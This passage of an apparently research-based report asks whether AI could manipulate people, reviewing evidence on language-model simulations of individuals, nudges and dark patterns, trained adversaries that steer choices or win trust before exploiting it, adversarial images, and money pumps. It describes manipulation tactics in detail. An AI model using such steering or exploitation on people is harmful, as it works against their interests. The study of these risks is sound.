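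The money games are closer to what a manipulator cares about, because they involve choices with consequences. Here the interviews didn't help, and Claude did no better than guessing the group's average every time. The smaller model had a lower error, but mainly because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Yet people's own choices in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for the simulations that used surveys or interviews. The participants had stable habits that the model failed to infer from what they said about themselves. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulations choosing the most profitable option more often than real people do.

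A manipulator also needs to predict how a push will change someone's choice, not just the choice itself. The same participants took part in five published experiments, and the simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, even when they used the interviews and surveys. They predicted much better which effects were larger, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. Five experiments are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a manipulator could use simulated people to choose between pushes while badly overestimating how well the best one would work.

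### Averages, choices and lives

Averages are easier to predict than individuals because the randomness in individual choices mostly cancels out in a large group. If each of 10,000 people independently has a 55% chance of saying yes, there is about a 95% chance that the share who say yes will fall between 54% and 56%.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop that predicts how groups of Europeans answer surveys, without interviews or records of individuals. It correctly predicted which way one group's opinions differed from another's 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. On new questions from survey series in its training data, about 4.5% of respondents would have to switch answers for its predictions to match reality, compared with 5.6% if every group were assumed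 to match the national result. The model's advantage is fairly small because the national result is already a good guide to most groups.

Predicting how a person's life will turn out is much harder. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes. They used rich data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed children and their families from birth. The best entries used machine learning but were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

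The errors depended strongly on which family the teams were trying to predict and only weakly on the technique they used. This suggests that the data lacked something important about those families or that chance played a large part. In either case, a better algorithm would not have helped much. The language models now used in simulations are far more capable than the methods of 2020, but they can't recover information that nobody collected. A life outcome also depends on employers, landlords, illnesses and other things besides the person's own choices.

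These results don't contradict one another because they concern different tasks. A political campaign that wants to shift an average can rely on predictions about groups, which are the most accurate of the three. A fraudster needs to predict something about one person's next choice, and today's models predict stated opinions moderately well but decisions about money much less well. An AI that planned to guide someone's career for ten years from a single forecast would do badly, but it might succeed without the forecast if it could keep observing and correcting, as with the chaotic systems described earlier.

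### Nudges outside the laboratory

Even a perfectly predictable bias is of little use to a manipulator if its effect is tiny. Research on nudges provides a large body of evidence about the size of such effects. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or significantly changing their cost, and many nudges deliberately use biases that psychologists discovered in the laboratory. One example is a default, an option that takes effect unless the person chooses something else.

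Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the nudged group and the comparison group divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The average effect was 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Converted to the scale of the logistic rule, an effect of that size would raise an undecided person's chance of choosing the nudged option from 50% to about 69%. Defaults had a larger average effect of 0.62.

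These averages are probably much too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Mertens and her colleagues found signs of this publication bias and called it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. They estimated a d of 0.04, which would raise an undecided person's chance of choosing the nudged option from 50% to only 52%.

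The reanalysis's findings are less dramatic than its title. Overall, the data fitted no average effect and some average effect about equally well. The evidence against an effect was strong for nudges that provide information and moderate for those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders. For nudges that rearrange the choice itself, including defaults, the estimated effect was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, which left open whether they have an effect on average.

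In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They make an exception for defaults, which they consider more dependable.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids much of the need for statistical correction because it includes every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, published or not. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small studies made worse. The 1.4-point estimate is the most convincing one for ordinary nudges, and it is small but clearly above zero.

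Reviews of related methods found similar results. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and training, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of health messages that tell people what others do, and the small benefit disappeared after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title by correcting for the same problem.

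Some nudges can have strong effects even when the average effect is small. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, looked at the most extreme studies in the Mertens data. In one, a Danish canteen labelled a vegetarian meal "dish of the day", and 4 of 37 students chose it, compared with 7 of 47 without the label. In another, an American cafeteria served pasta portions that were 50% larger, and customers ate far more (d = 3.08). Simmons and his colleagues argue that an average of such different studies has no useful meaning. Barbara Rolls, who led the pasta study, told them that it didn't involve a nudge.

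Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further in defence of nudges, pointing out that 91% of the published effects are positive and that the corrections produce an average near zero partly by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A symmetrical curve centred near zero contains about as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so the models imply that many failures went unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot. The published data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

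Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages mostly reflect how widely the effects vary, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations. They don't show that nudges usually work.

For a manipulator, however, the variation may matter more than the average. Suppose true effects vary around 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the spread that Replication Index obtained from Maier's method. Someone who could accurately test ten randomly chosen nudges and keep the best would, on average, get a d of about 0.5. Szaszi and his colleagues warn that differences in publication bias may account for much of the apparent spread, which would reduce the gain from testing. Still, a programme that tests many approaches on many people, as some trained adversaries do, has an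 advantage over a government department that picks one nudge in advance.

### Dark patterns

Commercial web designers have found stronger ways to influence people. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into particular actions. They typically exploit cognitive biases to sell people things they don't want or to get personal information they would rather keep private.

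Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on large samples that matched the American online population in age, race, sex, region and education. Strahilevitz (2022) described the first experiment in slides for California's privacy regulator, also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. Participants spent the first ten of the experiment's fifteen minutes answering questions about themselves. The researchers then offered them identity-theft protection. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged nobody and explained the deception afterwards.

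According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, people who faced aggressive dark patterns were roughly four times as likely to subscribe as people who did not, and many signed up without meaning to. If one person in ten would have subscribed anyway, an increase to four in ten equals a shift of about 1.8 units in the logistic rule with b = 1. A nudge with Mertens' uncorrected average effect of 0.43 equals a shift of about 0.8 units, and one with Maier's corrected average equals a shift of less than 0.1.

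Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) studied a milder version during ordinary browsing. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly varied the banners asking for permission to use cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other options behind an extra click increased acceptance the most, while purely visual tricks had a smaller effect.

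Differences between nudges and dark patterns help explain the gap in results. A nudge is supposed to leave the other options easy to choose, whereas a dark-pattern designer can hide the "no" button or make refusing tedious. Dark-pattern designers can also combine several tricks on the same screen. Academic nudge studies often isolate one technique, and Mertens and her colleagues excluded studies that combined several.

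The effect of an intervention also depends on the behaviour it targets. A single careless click can start a subscription that continues until the customer cancels it, but someone who wants to eat better has to make the effort at every meal. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, proposes sorting behaviours by whether they persist once chosen or need fresh effort each time, and then checking whether this explains which interventions work. Nobody has yet sorted the existing trials this way, but two examples from Mertens and her colleagues fit the idea. Organ-donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that register people by default, where staying registered takes no effort, although other differences between the countries may have affected that figure. Letters that compared American households' energy use with that of their neighbours reduced it by only 2%.

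The contrast may also be somewhat exaggerated. Maier's figure is an average over hundreds of studies, corrected for publication bias, while the fourfold increase comes from one experiment with a deliberately aggressive design. Participants had already spent ten minutes on a survey and may have been less careful than they would be with an unexpected bill at home. The randomised experiment is good evidence that some dark patterns work very well, but it doesn't show how well the average one works.

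Dark patterns also work partly through false information and added effort, which affect people with no bias at all, so their success doesn't measure the strength of bias alone. A "continue" button that secretly starts a subscription works like the swapped bottle labels described earlier, and would fool a perfectly coherent shopper too. If refusing takes ten minutes and the subscription costs very little, giving in may be a reasonable choice. Control of the screen is therefore useful to a manipulator. A chatbot that can only talk has to rely on its words, whereas an AI agent that fills in forms and makes bookings for someone can also decide which box is already ticked.

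## What happens when a machine is trained to steer human choices?

Machines trained to steer people have succeeded in several simple laboratory tasks. In the best-known experiment, people repeatedly chose between two equally rewarded options, and a program got them to pick its target option 70% of the time, when 50% would have been neutral. The program was a trained adversary, meaning that it was trained to choose inputs that move people's choices towards a target. Its designers didn't tell it which biases to exploit. It learned its tactics by practising on a computer model of human players, and its success depended on how closely real people resembled that model.

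### Practising on simulated people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained their adversaries on simulated people because an adversary needs hundreds of thousands of practice steps, far more than volunteers could provide. To build the simulation, they recorded people doing a task with no adversary present, then used their choices to train a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. This "learner model" uses a player's earlier choices and rewards to estimate how likely the player is to choose each option next.

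Next, they froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error to raise a score. The adversary scored a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. Finally, they tried the adversary on new people. The learner model now only tracked the live player instead of making choices itself, and the adversary used the model's running summary to set the next reward, a form of feedback control.

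In the main task, players chose between a left and a right square 100 times and saw after each choice whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary assigned a reward to the left square, the right square, both or neither. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on the target side. The researchers trained the learner model on data from 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target side 70% of the time.

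The adversary could do this because players never saw whether the other square would have given a reward. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target until the player settled on it. It then "burned" the other square's rewards by assigning them to trials on which the player was unlikely to choose that square. If a player is 90% likely to choose the target on each of 25 such trials, they would find only about two or three of the other square's 25 rewards. The adversary also spaced out the target's rewards, because an occasional win was enough to keep the player there. When the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

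One simulated player tended to switch back and forth, but in a pattern the adversary could exploit. After trying the other side and winning nothing, this player usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary therefore placed the other side's rewards on those trials, when the player was likely to miss them. It could not have steered someone who tossed a coin for every choice, because rewards would not have affected that person's choices.

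### Inducing mistakes and exploiting trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In the go/no-go task, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared on 90% of the 350 trials, and hold back when they saw another. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shape and had no information about how a particular person was responding. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

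That is about two extra mistakes in 350 trials, which is small in absolute terms, but the adversary changed only the order of the shapes. People made more mistakes late in the task, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It couldn't put them all there, because a sudden run of them would have made people alert again.

The trust game resembled ordinary manipulation more closely. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units of play money, worth a cent each, and could send some of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. The adversary played the trustee. Its learner model was based on the choices of 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

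In a trust game, an adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid investors generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When an investor began with a very small sum, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more from its 209 investors than a trustee repaying at random. The adversary learned to win people's trust before exploiting it because this raised its earnings in training, not because anyone had programmed it to.

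The researchers also trained an adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it left a smaller gap than random repayment did. It too made high repayments early to build trust. So the method can also steer people towards outcomes that are good for them, but an investor can't tell from generous early repayments which kind of trustee they are playing with.

### When the model of the victim is wrong

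In the two-option task, the adversary did better against simulated players, who chose the target 76.4% of the time, than against real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those they used for training. They also note that the learner model was trained only on ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations an adversary creates. A manipulator trained on a simulation may therefore learn tricks that don't work on real people.

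An adversary does much worse against a kind of learner it wasn't trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary on Q-learners, artificial players that keep a running estimate of what each option pays and usually choose the option with the higher estimate. Q-learners chose this adversary's target option 73.4% of the time, but simulated humans did so only 58.1% of the time. When the adversary trained on simulated humans faced Q-learners, they chose its target only 55.2% of the time. Both mismatched tests used simulated players, according to the paper's supplement, so they don't show how far the adversary trained on Q-learners would have steered real people.

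Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same weakness in simulations of the task. A program that adjusted rewards after every choice got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target option 70% of the time when it was designed for Q-learners, but 52% when it was designed for another model of learning. A simple schedule that put all the target option's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end got 55%. So a sophisticated manipulator can do worse than a simple schedule if it is wrong about how its victim learns.

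This gives the resistance argument some support, because people are harder to steer when a manipulator has misunderstood how they learn. But the protection is weak if people resemble one another. An adversary built from records of 484 people worked on 157 others, without any information about them before they started playing.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein had designed the two-option task for a public contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They called the use of models "choice engineering" and the use of rules of thumb "choice architecture", the usual name for designing nudges. Entrants had to get people to favour one option while giving each option 25 rewards over 100 trials.

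The competition had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule of rewards in advance, so every player assigned to an entry got the same schedule. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, so an entrant with an accurate model could search for a good one by computer, while the others had to rely on intuition. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted programs that could respond to each player's choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online.

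The most successful program was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The idea came from informal tests on colleagues. One designer recalls in the blog post *Behind RaCaS* that people kept saying they had figured out the logic of the rewards. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will keep choosing an option to follow it.

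RaCaS therefore made the target's rewards regular. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, then every fourth again and finally every third. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only when the player committed to the target again. RaCaS placed most of the other option's rewards on trials when a reward on the target was due, because players then had the least reason to switch. It saved the rest for the end.

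Players chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version of RaCaS and 69.2% with a slightly different one, or 69.8% across all 262 players. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say exactly why the pattern worked. Players may have liked being able to predict rewards, felt more in control, or disliked uncertainty.

Individual players varied widely. The designers report a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 1.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points between players. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, RaCaS steered about seven players in eight to the target more than half the time, even though the target received only about 70% of all choices.

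Players who followed the pattern found fewer rewards. Those who split their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% going to the target, found 28 on average, while the others found 24.6. RaCaS players as a group averaged about 25, which is what they could have expected from tossing a coin. The pattern seems to have kept many of them from doing better than that, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because players who explored more may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

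### Did psychology or mathematics win?

The designers of RaCaS present their victory as evidence for qualitative psychology, because they started from an intuition about human motivation and used no mathematical model of learning. The competition's organisers reached the opposite conclusion. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) found that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, including following recent trends, repeating the last choice and exploring.

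The two claims are compatible if, as it appears, they refer to different tracks. CATIE produced the best fixed schedule, and RaCaS beat it by about five percentage points using feedback on each player's choices. That advantage is weak evidence about whether psychology or mathematics works better, because only RaCaS could respond to players.

Within each track, the gap between the mathematical and intuitive approaches looks small. Hebrew University reports that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition. But the RaCaS team also entered an intuitive fixed schedule, which got about 64% and, according to *Behind RaCaS*, did not differ significantly from the winner. Among programs that respond to the player, RaCaS can be compared with the mathematical adversary that Dezfouli and his colleagues trained, which played under the same rules but in a separate experiment.

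| Design | Basis | Responds to the player? | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS team's fixed schedule | Psychological intuition | No | about 64% |
| CATIE schedule | Mathematical model | No | about 65% |
| RaCaS | Psychological intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Trained adversary | Neural network fitted to players | Yes | 70% |

The figure for CATIE is an estimate from the size of RaCaS's lead. The table suggests that a good hunch about people can work as well as a trained model, at least in a task this simple. A fixed schedule, which doesn't respond to a player's choices, gained about 15 points over an even split, compared with 20 for the best programs. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from habits that players shared rather than from adapting to each individual.

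The hand-written rule and the trained network may have tied because about 70% is close to the limit under these rules, or the tie may be a coincidence between two early attempts. Shani-Narkiss and his colleagues made several arbitrary choices in designing RaCaS and regard its result as a lower bound on what the idea could achieve.

### Who resists?

George, Iyer and colleagues examined how adversaries change people's behaviour in the two-option and go/no-go tasks in *Attractor Inversion* (2026). They fitted networks with only four memory cells, small enough to inspect, and looked for fixed points. A fixed point is the level at which a modelled player's preference settles if the same thing keeps happening.

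When players kept choosing the same option and winning nothing, their preference for it settled at −0.24 in ordinary play but at +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing that option again, as their units suggest, they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. Players normally drifted away from an option that kept losing, but under the adversary they stuck with it. George and colleagues found no significant change in how players responded to winning. This pattern fits the tactic of spacing out the target's rewards, which works only if players tolerate a run of losses.

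George and his colleagues report that 36% of people resisted the adversary, and that these people were close to indifferent at baseline. A person's baseline fixed point predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The adversary had the largest effect on people who would ordinarily have been quickest to abandon a losing option. The researchers conclude that someone could identify vulnerable people before manipulation begins.

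Some of that correlation may be a product of arithmetic. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, a person with a low baseline has more room to rise. Even if people's final preferences were unrelated to their baselines, the change would fall by one unit for every extra unit of baseline. The reported slope is −0.86, close to the −1 that this would produce. A stronger test would measure people's baselines, predict who will resist, and check the predictions against how often they then choose the target.

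The researchers propose using their method for defence. An auditor could fit one of these small networks to the records of an app's users and flag anyone whose fixed points had moved outside the normal range. The alarms would need careful calibration, because a large change in a fitted model can accompany a small change in behaviour. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32, but the adversary that Dezfouli and his colleagues tested on that task caused only about two extra mistakes per person.

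### Images that fool machines and people

Adversarial attacks began in machine vision, when researchers discovered that tiny changes to a photograph's pixels could make a neural network mistake an elephant for a clock, though the picture looked the same to people. Experiments now show that similar attacks can work on people, although their strength depends heavily on which network is used to design the image. AI Impacts expects chaos in the brain to make such attacks on people less likely.

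Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people altered images so briefly that they often made mistakes. When people had to choose between two wrong answers, the alterations biased them towards the one the attack was designed to produce. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people and machines agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement varied greatly from image to image. The agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it fell almost to chance when they controlled for such factors.

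Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, designed an experiment that makes guessing a less likely explanation. They made two nearly identical versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, altering one so that a network would classify it as a cat and the other so that the network would classify it as a truck. People could look for as long as they liked before choosing which version was more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Both versions contained the same object and similar amounts of distortion, so a general preference for the clearer image couldn't explain why people's answers changed with the question.

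Averaged over all sizes of alteration, people chose the version the attack favoured about 56% of the time. When the alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 256, they did so 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to design the images. The effect on people was real but very small, and they did not mistake an omelette for a cat. Veerabadran and his colleagues point out that a weak effect on each person can still be reliable across a large population.

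Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by using a better model of human vision. They used "robustified" networks, which had been trained on adversarial images so that small alterations would no longer change their answers. Changing such a network's answer requires altering features that also matter to people. Viewers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, viewers chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary network did not steer viewers toward the targeted animal.

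These alterations were less than a quarter the size of the typical difference between two photographs, but they were big enough to add recognisable features of another animal. A viewer who reports a bird after bird-like features were added to a photograph of a dog is making a somewhat reasonable mistake. The experiment is stronger evidence that machines can find efficient ways to change what people see than that an invisible pattern can control them.

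Attackers can also tailor images to individuals, but so far this has added only modestly to their power. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected about 500 judgements of ambiguous handwritten digits from each of 18 people and fitted a network to each person. They then created images meant to make one person see, for example, a 3 and another see a 5. The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits, in either order, was 3 percentage points higher than in the first round. Among those images, the share in which each person saw the digit intended for them was 12 points higher.

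Even the best current models fail to match human vision in some cases. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) created 1,008 images that pairs of adversarially robust networks classified differently, each with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifications. Each network matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

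The chance-level scores partly follow from the design. Every choice agreed with exactly one of the two competing networks, so the two had to average 50%. None of the four networks did noticeably better than the others, which is more informative. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robustified networks that had played no part in creating the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. An attacker who relied on any one of these networks would sometimes change an image in a way that affects the network but not the viewer, much as an adversary trained on Q-learners wasted effort on simulated humans.

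### From the laboratory to ordinary life

In some ways, these experiments made steering easy. Players in the two-option task had no reason to prefer the left square to the right, and a wrong choice cost them at most a cent. On the logistic scale used earlier, raising an undecided person's chance of choosing the target option from 50% to 70% takes a push of about 0.85 units. That push is about as strong as the average published nudge before correction for publication bias, and less than half as strong as the aggressive dark patterns. As the earlier table showed, a push of that size barely moves someone who is firmly opposed.

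The adversary also controlled everything that players learned about the two squares, and it had 100 chances to influence them. Few manipulators have that much control over a person's surroundings. Players couldn't ask a friend which square was giving more rewards or read a review, and they didn't know that anyone was trying to influence them. Their situation was more like using a slot machine or a mobile game than working in a bank, where a clerk who receives a false invoice can telephone the supplier.

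In other ways, the experiments made steering hard. The adversary in the two-option task couldn't speak, lie about a reward or pay more for the target option. It could only choose when to give small wins. Its learner model had just ten memory cells. A manipulator today could use a far more capable model of human choice, such as Centaur, and could talk with the person it was trying to steer. But better models wouldn't remove the problem of practising on a simulation. Even the simulated people that Park and his colleagues built with Claude greatly exaggerated the effects of experiments.

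The image experiments are a less useful guide to persuasion, because recognising an animal in a fifth of a second isn't much like deciding whom to trust. Veerabadran and his colleagues do not settle whether a similar attack could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. The trust game is the closest of these tasks to a real swindle, since investors could protect themselves at any time by keeping their money. Many of them kept investing with a trustee that was preparing to stop repaying them, but they had played only ten rounds with it and stood to lose at most a few dollars.

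## Do inconsistent preferences make people easier to exploit?

Inconsistent preferences can make a person exploitable, but people seem to lose fairly little from them in practice. Perfectly consistent preferences would not make anyone safe from exploitation either. Exploitability is the degree to which someone else can profit from a person's pattern of choices at that person's expense. It is narrower than susceptibility to steering. A program that gets someone to pick the left square has steered her, but it has exploited her only if she ends up worse off.

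### The axioms of coherent choice

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves like a utility maximiser exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, any of which people can break.

| Axiom | What it requires | How someone might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. | She can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle it. |
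| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. | She can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so she doesn't care which she gets. But she prefers three lumps to one. |
| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse. | She prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second. |
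| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which she prefers. | She prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. |

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses the egg and the album in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The other examples come from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The egg example breaks completeness because a truly indifferent person would let the extra dollar decide. The gambles break independence because the later pair is the earlier pair with a one-in-three chance of winning nothing added to each gamble.

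### How a money pump works

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a trader 1 euro to swap any option for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again and is 3 euros poorer, and the trader can start over.

Such a cycle needn't be absurd. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who can choose among three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers the higher rank when it costs her $500 in salary, but not when it costs $1,000. A corrupt dean charges her $20 each time she switches to a contract she prefers. After three switches, she is back on her original contract and has lost $60.

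Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes used a story of this kind in 1955 to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. In Gustafsson's more careful version, the argument has roughly these premises:

1. A person with cyclic preferences will pay some small amount for each swap, because she prefers each new option by some margin.
2. In some possible series of offers, she therefore pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming.
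3. It is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free.
4. If a set of preferences forces someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

*The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) notes that philosophers have disputed both the step from cyclic preferences to exploitation and the one from exploitation to irrationality. The fourth premise is the most relevant to manipulation. Gustafsson needs it because he accepts that people may never meet anyone like the dean, which he says makes no difference to his argument. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that people with cyclic preferences lose money in real life.

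Gustafsson also requires that the trader know no more than the victim about the coming offers, since being outwitted by someone better informed isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Real fraudsters depend on knowing more than their victims, so the argument leaves out most of what people ordinarily call exploitation.

### Foresight and refusal

A victim who knows which offers are coming can escape the simple pump by reasoning backwards. She can see that if she accepts the second offer, she will also accept the third and end up with A, 3 euros poorer. If she refuses the second offer, she keeps C and has paid only 1 euro. She prefers C to A, so she refuses. As in an ordinary purchase, she has paid 1 euro for something she likes better than what she had.

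A cleverer trader can use this foresight to exploit her. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) defend a money pump that works on people who reason backwards in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The trader first offers to go away for 1 euro. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A. She knows she would accept C at the end, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A for 1 euro and ending up with B. She prefers to keep A, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she would trade it for B.

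She might instead resolve in advance to refuse every offer. Gustafsson examines six versions of this reply and argues that none of them succeeds as a defence of cyclic preferences. If she still wants C when the last offer comes, refusing it goes against her own preference. If making the resolution changes what she wants, she has given up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but the trader still can't take money from someone who refuses to deal with him, whether or not she is rational.

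### Incomplete preferences

Most people have some options they can't rank, but it is less clear that this makes them exploitable. Suppose a trader offers the owner of the Fabergé egg the wedding album in exchange for it. She can't rank the two, so she might accept. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. She can't rank the egg minus a dollar against the album either, so she might accept again and end up with the egg and a dollar less.

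But her preferences don't force her to accept both offers. Thornley proposes that she protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the egg minus a dollar because she has already turned down the egg. Thornley shows that the rule never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards.

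Thornley disputes a belief among AI safety researchers that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. He finds that none of the theorems they cite proves this. Exploitation does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The complete class theorem is about needlessly bad strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they are much weaker if his argument for completeness fails.

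Gustafsson replies with a longer series of offers in which, he argues, a person with incomplete preferences is rationally required to pay for what she could have kept. His argument assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice. On this view, the egg she gave up is a sunk cost, and Thornley's rule is a mistake because it lets past options affect her choice. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, likewise holds that incomplete preferences already leave a person open to money pumps. One could also object that someone who follows Thornley's rule behaves more and more as if she had completed her preferences, since each choice limits what she will accept later.

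A more practical problem with the rule is that ordinary people have to remember what they gave up. A trader can make that harder by waiting a few months between offers or by describing the egg differently the second time. But the trader also takes a risk, because if she accepts the album and then stops, he has only exchanged an album for an egg.

### Pumping real people

Psychologists have found an inconsistency that a trader could exploit. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two bets and later to price each one separately. One bet offered a high chance of a small prize, such as a 90% chance of €10, and the other a lower chance of a bigger prize, such as a 20% chance of €50. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people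 set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, which would leave the riskier bet's price too high if they stopped too soon.

To run the money pump, a trader sells someone the riskier bet at the high price she puts on it, lets her swap it for the safer bet she prefers, and buys that bet back at the lower price she puts on it. In one recorded interview, an experimenter did this to a participant, who paid 550 points for the first bet and got 401 back for the second. The experimenter, now 149 points ahead, explained that he could repeat the trades indefinitely. The participant laughed, asked how many times they were going to do this, and conceded that the answers were inconsistent.

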